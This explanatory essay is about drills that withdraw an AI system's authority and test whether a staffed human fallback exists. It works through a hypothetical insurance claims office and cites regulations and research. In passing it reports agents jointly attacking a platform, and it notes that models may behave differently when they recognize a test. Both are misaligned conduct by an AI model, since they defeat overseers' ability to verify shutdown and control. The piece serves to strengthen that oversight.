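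There are two weak points. First, the bank proposes its own limit and scenarios, so it could decide that losing every AI provider at once isn't plausible, though that became harder to argue after September. Second, the Financial Conduct Authority lets firms test on paper, by simulation or on live systems, so a bank could conclude from a paper test that 200 trained analysts would be available when only a dozen would come if called in.

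| Rule | Document | Test | Result required | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montana bill as introduced | Risk management policy with a fallback | Yes, of the policy | Return to human control in a "reasonable" time; continued operation | Amended before passage |
| Montana law as enacted | "Reasonable" risk management policy | None | None | In force since April 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | Safety protocol | Of the model's dangers, not of customers' fallbacks | Prompt shutdown of the model | Vetoed in September 2024 |
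| DORA | Continuity, recovery and exit plans | At least yearly for continuity plans; periodic for exit plans | Recovery within the firm's own targets | In force; applied since January 2025 |
| UK financial rules | Written self-assessment | Scenario tests, possibly on paper | Disruption stays within the firm's own limit | In force; full compliance due since March 2025 |

Of the rules in force, only the financial ones require both a test and a level of service. They leave the choice of fallback to the firm, which is reasonable because another computer system is often faster and more accurate than a room of analysts. The Montana bill as introduced is the only text in the table that mentions human control, and it does not specify how many people that would take or how long they would have to sustain it.

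## How a drill of withdrawing AI authority could expose a missing fallback

In a "stand-down drill", an organization orders its AI agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped and can no longer reach its systems. An agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it act on files, accounts and other programs. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that organizations should not give agents access to their systems until they are sure the agents will obey such an order. It recommends testing agents as a team, because in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately jointly attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

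Tsipursky outlines a demanding version of this drill for internet providers in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a message to a supplier and an account update that wait in a queue. Halfway through, the employee withdraws permission. Because a green light on a dashboard isn't enough, someone then checks independently whether the queued actions stopped, the agent's passwords no longer work, the tasks it had delegated ended, and the logs recorded all this. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* adds that a payment instruction the agent has already passed to another system may go through after the agent has stopped.

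A company could pass all of these checks even if nobody there still knew how to do the agent's work. Jonathan Shelby, a computer scientist at Oxford, addresses this problem in *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026). He asks banks and other regulated firms to sort the AI they depend on by what would happen without it. A system is "substitutable" if the firm could switch to another model or supplier, "degradable" if the service could continue at a reduced level by hand or with simple rules, and "irreducible" if nothing could take over.

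Firms often record human oversight as the fallback for an AI system. Under Shelby's "fallback doctrine", this counts only if the human path has staff, they can still do the job without the AI, and the firm exercises the path often enough to keep it working. A fallback that is documented but has no resources "is not a control". If the firm has closed the old manual process or let it decay, Shelby calls the fallback "fictional" and the AI irreducible, even if the firm's records list a fallback. This resembles Clarke's fantasy documents, except that Clarke's planners promised things nobody had ever managed, while a bank's manual process may have worked for thirty years before the bank dismantled it.

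A fallback can disappear gradually. In one of Shelby's examples, a firm uses an AI assistant to answer customers and keeps a call center large enough to take over. He warns that the firm will be tempted to shrink the call center. If the plan stays the same, each round of cuts makes it a little less accurate. Switching the AI off won't reverse those cuts. *AI Debris* (2026) points out that removing a system does not restore the human capacity it displaced.

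*How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, a Eurasia Review opinion article about military systems, calls for proof that a withdrawal of AI authority reaches every delegated process. It also calls for operators to practice essential work without the AI, so that dependence never makes a withdrawal impractical.

### A claims office that passes its drill

A hypothetical insurance office shows how much the two results can differ. The office used to have 100 staff, who each settled 20 claims in an eight-hour day, 2,000 in total. An AI system now settles most claims, and 15 staff remain to handle disputes and unusual cases. The office's continuity plan still provides for processing claims by hand if the AI is unavailable.

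The managers announce a two-hour drill. On the day, engineers revoke the AI's access and confirm that it has stopped, and five experienced employees settle 25 claims by hand without a mistake. Five people working at the old rate should settle exactly that many in two hours, so nobody worked slowly or cheated. The drill report records a successful withdrawal and a working fallback.

| | Drill | Withdrawal for five working days |
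|---|---|---|
| Staff | 5, chosen by managers | 15, if nobody is away |
| Claims arriving | 25 | 10,000 |
| Claims settled | 25 | 1,500 |
| Claims waiting at the end | 0 | 8,500 |

In a real withdrawal, 15 people can settle 300 claims a day, so the backlog grows by 1,700 a day and reaches 8,500 after five days. The same 15 would need more than 28 working days to clear it, even if no new claims came in.

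These figures assume that the staff have lost no skill. If they worked at half their old speed, the backlog would be 9,250 claims. The loss of staff would account for 8,500 of those and the loss of skill for the other 750, so a drill in this office that tested only each person's competence would miss most of the problem.

Whether the office has failed depends on what it promised and for how long. Suppose that it settles claims in the order they arrive and that the AI clears the whole backlog as soon as it comes back. If *D* is the length of the withdrawal in working days, *c* the number of claims staff can settle in a day and *a* the number that arrive, then

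longest wait = *D* × (1 − *c*/*a*)

If the office settles 300 claims a day while 2,000 arrive, the longest wait is 85% of the length of the withdrawal. If the office promises a decision within five working days, it can narrowly keep that promise through a five-day withdrawal, when the longest wait is 4.25 days. In a ten-day withdrawal the longest wait is 8.5 days, which breaks the promise. To keep it for ten days, the office would have to settle 1,000 claims a day, which takes 50 people.

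So the 15 staff are a fallback for a short outage, such as the overlapping AI failures of September 2026, which ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* puts at two to three hours. They could not cover an outage like the suspension of Claude Fable 5 that June, which lasted about 12 working days, and the drill could not show whether a fallback would work for a long outage or only a short one.

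The conditions below for a better drill are inferences from exercises that went wrong in other fields. They have not been tried together, and nobody has shown that a drill built on them would predict how well an organization copes with losing an AI system.

### The order, the staff and the workload

Engineers at Quarantine Power Station tested a restart under easier conditions than those of the restart they later needed. An office can make the same mistake by letting the AI finish its queue and file its open cases before the drill begins. A real withdrawal caused by a government order or a routing error would leave hundreds of claims half processed, with notes that only the AI had been using. The drill should follow the written procedure for a real withdrawal, including the interruption of unfinished work at the start.

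The drill should also begin with whoever would really give the order, who may be hard to identify. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the control structure of a typical leading AI developer from published safety frameworks and other public documents. They found a named role with authority to expand the use of a model but none with authority to reduce it. They acknowledge that such a person may well exist inside the companies. But an office that really lacks one could spend the first hours of a withdrawal on phone calls to find someone who can approve it. Engineers who schedule the drill themselves skip that step, so they will never notice the gap.

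The drill should test whoever is on shift, not a hand-picked team like the ones managers reportedly used at the Y-12 weapons plant. With only 15 claims staff, the office can test everyone who isn't on leave or sick. TV Tech's *The Broadcast Fault Drill That Keeps New Engineers Ready to Go Live* describes a related risk for television stations, which may own excellent backup equipment that only one veteran knows how to switch over. Some drills should therefore fall on the veteran's day off.

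This office would fail a drill at full volume. In two hours at the normal rate, it would receive 500 claims, and all 15 staff together would settle 75. Jackson and McKay's point about small incidents applies here, since almost any organization can handle 25 claims.

The mix of work matters as well as the amount. In November 2026, a hidden bug caused Microsoft 365 to fail around the world when routine maintenance sent traffic down a network path that had not carried real load before. ITWeb's *Why failover testing matters*, written for a company that sells recovery services, reports Microsoft's explanation that its normal load tests missed the bug because the traffic in its test labs differed from live traffic. A drill that uses twenty-five simple claims for broken windscreens differs from an ordinary day in much the same way. A realistic load would include suspected fraud, missing documents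 and calls from people asking where their money is.

A two-hour drill at full volume doesn't test reserves that take longer to run out. The circuit breaker at Quarantine had enough stored energy for a few attempts, and only repeated use showed how few. A claims office has reserves too, in overtime and the slack before deadlines. Staff working 12-hour days could settle 450 claims a day, though probably not for a month. If the office promises decisions within five days, the first late one comes on the sixth day, so a four-day drill would show no late decisions even if the office was falling behind. The examiner can calculate the backlog in advance, but can't predict how staff will work in their third week of overtime.

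An organization may also plan to rehire former staff or train new ones. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, warn that a promise to retrain can't serve as a reserve, because people in training can't protect decisions that fall due before they finish. In their example, an organization loses 10% of its capability each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To stay at the required level until then, it must start with 1/0.9³, or 1.372, times that level. Under those assumptions, an office that needs 50 trained people would have to start with 69.

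### AI inside the fallback

During Facebook's outage in 2021, engineers couldn't use their repair tools because the tools ran on the network that had failed. According to ITPro's *The latest Microsoft outage won't be the last*, some firms similarly couldn't open their incident response plans during the Microsoft outage, apparently because they had stored the plans in a service that was down.

AI can be hidden in a fallback in the same way. The claims staff may search old cases, read scanned forms or translate letters with software that calls an AI model in the background, perhaps the same model the office has withdrawn. Before the drill, engineers should trace every program the staff will use and switch off whatever depends on that model or its supplier. An office may reasonably plan to use another model as its fallback, but it should declare this, and the certificate should not describe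 the fallback as manual.

Employees can also bring in AI themselves. ITPro's *Looking for workarounds* reports an analysis by CultureAI, a security company, which found that one in 11 users of Microsoft's Copilot assistant turned to another AI tool during the November outage. About 40% of those who switched used free accounts or tools that needed no account, and a third of that group entered personal or sensitive business data. CultureAI has a commercial interest in the problem, and its figures suggest that most people didn't switch. But in an office of 15, one in 11 is one or two people, and in a team of five, one person secretly using AI on a phone could noticeably improve the team's result in the drill.

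Gan and Gan show how misleading such help can be, using a mathematical model of organizations whose staff look for errors with an automated checker. With the most informative checker, an organization catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works. It therefore sees little reason to have its staff practice without it, and catches only 21.5% when the checker first fails. With the least informative checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. These numbers illustrate a mechanism and do not come from real workplaces. If real organizations behave like this, a drill that leaves the checker on would give the higher score to the organization that does worse when the checker fails.

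The grading needs the same care. If examiners compare each manual decision with what the AI would have decided, an employee who catches an AI mistake loses marks, while one who makes the same mistakes as the AI gets full marks. Carlucci and colleagues describe a slower version of this problem in software companies. As an AI agent writes more of a company's code and tests, its own judgments gradually become the standard by which reviewers judge its later work. They inferred this from public documents and haven't confirmed that it happens. The office can avoid the problem by having two experienced claims handlers separately decide a sample of cases before the drill, without seeing the AI's answers. If it no longer has two people who can do that, it has already found a weakness in its fallback.

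### An examiner who can fail the office

In Millennium Challenge, the control group changed the rules when the American side got into difficulty. An office whose staff settle 300 claims a day could similarly decide afterward that 300 was always the target. The managers and the examiner should agree in writing beforehand on the number of claims per day, the acceptable error rate, the longest wait and the number of days. A limit on the longest wait, and not just on the average, prevents a few terrible delays from being hidden by the quick decisions. Eurasia Review makes this point about the time it takes to revoke an AI's authority.

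The office could set a target below 2,000 claims. If 200 of each day's claims are urgent, such as those from families whose roofs have blown off, 15 people can settle all of them and some others. The office could honestly pass a drill for urgent claims, provided it had declared that target and could sort the claims without the AI.

The written criteria should also cover help from controllers and missing evidence. If a controller has to remind the staff which form to use, the exercise can continue as training, but the task counts as failed for certification. If the logs are incomplete, nobody can tell whether the AI stopped or the staff worked alone. Eurasia Review calls control "unverified" when evidence is missing or unreliable, so a drill with incomplete logs should end without a certificate.

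All this requires an examiner who has nothing to lose by reporting a failure. In a war game before Midway, Japanese umpires canceled the sinking of carriers, and U.S. Joint Forces Command refereed a test of its own ideas. The examiner of the claims office shouldn't report to the manager who bought the AI or depend on the office for next year's contract, and should choose the date and the sample of claims. A group with an interest in finding faults, such as one representing policyholders, could also watch the drill and question the result, much as the county's lawyers did at Shoreham.

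Even a completely independent examiner who followed Quarantine's test procedure would have passed the station. The examiner, or somebody on the team, also has to know how claims work.

A failed drill also needs a consequence, or its lessons will be neglected like those from Exercise Cygnus. Tsipursky wants a failed shutdown test to trigger a repair before an agent receives wider permissions. The same rule could apply to the fallback, with the office barred from giving the AI another type of claim until staff have shown they can take back the types it already handles. This would give managers a reason to make repairs, but also a reason to game the drill.

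### What the certificate covers and when it lapses

To avoid a repeat of Quarantine, the certificate should state exactly what the drill tested. For the claims office, it would say that five selected employees settled 25 claims in two hours with the AI off, on a date they knew in advance. It would also say that the drill did not test normal volume, the ordinary shift or anything longer than a morning. A board member who read this would know what to ask next, but would have no reason to ask anything if the certificate said only "manual fallback tested successfully". The certificate should also list the faults the drill found that nobody has yet repaired, so that nobody is reassured merely because a repair program exists, as Matt Hancock was by the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board.

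Some events should end the certificate immediately. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a new model can change how a system behaves overnight while the monitoring is still calibrated to the old one. Eurasia Review would require a reassessment after a new model, an added tool, a wider permission or a change in what the AI may delegate. These changes mainly affect the off switch, while the fallback depends more on the number of trained staff. If the office has shown that 50 people can do the work, the certificate should lapse when the number of trained staff falls to 49, so someone in the personnel department needs to know the minimum.

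The certificate should also expire, because unused skills fade. Rules in other professions offer a rough guide to how long it should last. According to Gan and Gan, a licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to stay on active status. One who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. An airline pilot needs three takeoffs and landings in the type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. These are minimums for practice, and reactor operators also take an operating test every year. Nobody has worked out equivalent minimums for settling insurance claims or most other work that AI has taken over, so any expiry date would be partly a guess.

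The office could improve on the guess by measuring how well staff work without the AI. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) recommends tracking operators' capacity over time instead of only at certification, and treating their unaided performance as an indicator of readiness. If each employee worked one morning a month without the AI, the office could record their speed and accuracy, and the staff would get some practice. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) identifies the pattern to watch for, in which assisted output rises while unaided performance weakens.

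### Planting faults to check the drill

Even a careful drill may be unable to reveal certain faults, and a series of passes won't show which. Software engineers face the same problem when testers stop finding bugs, because either the program is clean or the testers are missing things. One way to tell is fault seeding. Somebody secretly adds known bugs to the program and counts how many the testers find. If *S* is the number of planted bugs, *s* the number of those that the testers find, and *n* the number of genuine bugs they find along the way, then

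estimated number of genuine bugs = *n* × *S*/*s*

Suppose a developer plants 20 bugs, and the testers find 15 of them and 30 genuine ones. They appear to be catching three-quarters of the bugs, so the program probably had about 40 genuine ones, about ten of which they have not found.

To check a withdrawal drill in the same way, a small team from outside the office could secretly give the fallback a fault serious enough to make it miss its target, then see whether the office fails the drill. The team might disable a third of the staff's passwords for the manual claims system, swap the current table of payment limits for last year's, or tell eight people to stay at home. If the office passes anyway, the drill can't detect that fault. The team would test other faults in other rehearsals, keeping a list of them all and undoing each one afterward.

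The share of planted faults that the drill misses estimates its false-pass rate, an input to the formula for the value of a pass. The table starts from even odds and assumes, as before, that a capable office passes 95% of the time.

| Planted faults caught | Estimated false-pass rate | Probability that the office is capable, after a pass | Range, given only ten faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 70% | About 58% | 50% to 73% |
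| 9 of 10 | 10% | About 90% | 68% to over 99% |

The first drill has little value as a certificate and the second has a good deal, but ten faults are too few to measure either drill precisely. The last column uses 95% confidence limits for the share caught, and the two ranges overlap slightly, so even a drill that catches nine of the ten faults could be much weaker than it looks.

The calculation also assumes that planted faults resemble real ones in kind and in how hard they are to find, which is doubtful. People plant faults they can imagine and easily reverse, such as a disabled password. Nobody at Quarantine would have planted a conflict between the relay settings and a hard start, since anyone who had thought of it would have fixed it. The real false-pass rate is therefore probably higher than the estimate. The team could narrow the gap by copying faults from actual failures, such as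 GitLab's rejected warning emails or Facebook's repair tools, and by keeping the people who designed the drill from choosing the faults.

An offsetting error is that the estimate is for an office with only one serious fault. An office with several is easier to catch, because the drill would have to miss all of them. If an office has three faults and the drill has an independent 70% chance of missing each, it will miss all three about 34% of the time.

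Trainers already plant misleading information for a different purpose, to test people. TV Tech proposes a drill in which a novice engineer diagnoses a fault using deliberately misleading material. It illustrates the problem with an AI-generated summary that confidently blames the wrong cause and recommends restarting network equipment. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* proposes trials that introduce controlled AI errors and record whether users notice them. The trials would also temporarily remove the AI to see whether work continues safely.

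The usual withdrawal drill starts with an order to stop, so it doesn't test whether anyone would realize that an order is needed. Shelby describes "silent degradation", in which a model keeps answering on time and in the right format while its answers get worse. To test whether staff would notice, the claims office could feed some wrong AI decisions into a test queue in the weeks before a drill. If nobody noticed them, then in a real failure the order to stop might never be given, even with a perfect off switch and 50 trained staff ready.

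### Harm to the public and the cost of realism

A five-day live drill at this office would delay 8,500 claims, some from people who badly need the money. It would also be unnecessary, because anyone can calculate the shortfall without switching anything off. Fifteen people handling 20 claims each can process only 300 of the 2,000 claims that arrive each day. A realistic drill makes sense only for an organization that has enough staff, on paper, to handle its workload.

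An office that does pass could start with a replay. Its staff would process copies of last month's claims, delivered at the rate they originally arrived, while the AI continued to serve customers, so no claimant would wait longer. The replay would test whether staff could handle the volume accurately and keep up the pace, but not whether they could deal with impatient callers or make real payments. Someone would also have to cover the staff's usual work.

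The office could then withdraw the AI from live claims in one small region, and later in several, as Meta worked up from small data centers to large ones. It would need a stopping rule, such as bringing the AI back if any urgent claim has waited more than a day. Stopping would protect the claimants, and the drill would count as failed. Even a small live test is too risky for some services. TV Tech rules out deliberately interrupting a live broadcast or triggering a real emergency alert. An ambulance service might never go beyond a replay, and its certificate should then state that nobody has tested the fallback on real calls.

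An AI model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, so a drill in which it stops cleanly provides weaker evidence about the off switch than about the staff who take over.

The other common objection is cost. A ten-day drill with 50 people takes 500 working days of staff time. Keeping 35 more trained people than the office now employs takes about 7,700 working days a year, at 220 days each. The drill therefore uses less than a fifteenth of the staff time that the fallback needs each year, and managers who call a realistic drill too expensive may be objecting to the expense of having a fallback at all. The extra people could spend their time checking samples of the AI's decisions, which would also keep them in practice if they decided each case before seeing the AI's answer.

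In Gan and Gan's model, the cost of guaranteeing that staff will catch at least half of all errors during any interruption depends on how good the automated checker is. With the two weaker checkers, the guarantee costs nothing extra, because the organization keeps enough skill anyway. With the best checker, it adds about 15% to the organization's lowest achievable cost. A cheaper measure for emergencies is to have staff accept false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5%. The organization that relied on the best checker then catches 50.6% of errors at the start of an interruption instead of 21.5%. In a claims office, though, every false alarm is a valid claim that somebody has to examine again, so this measure would lengthen the backlog.

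An office may reasonably decide that 35 more salaries cost too much given the chance of a long outage. It should then record the AI as irreducible for any outage longer than a few days and tell its regulator, so that nobody relies on a manual fallback the office doesn't have. It should put its effort into being able to change suppliers. Shelby recommends much the same for AI systems that cannot be given a fallback.
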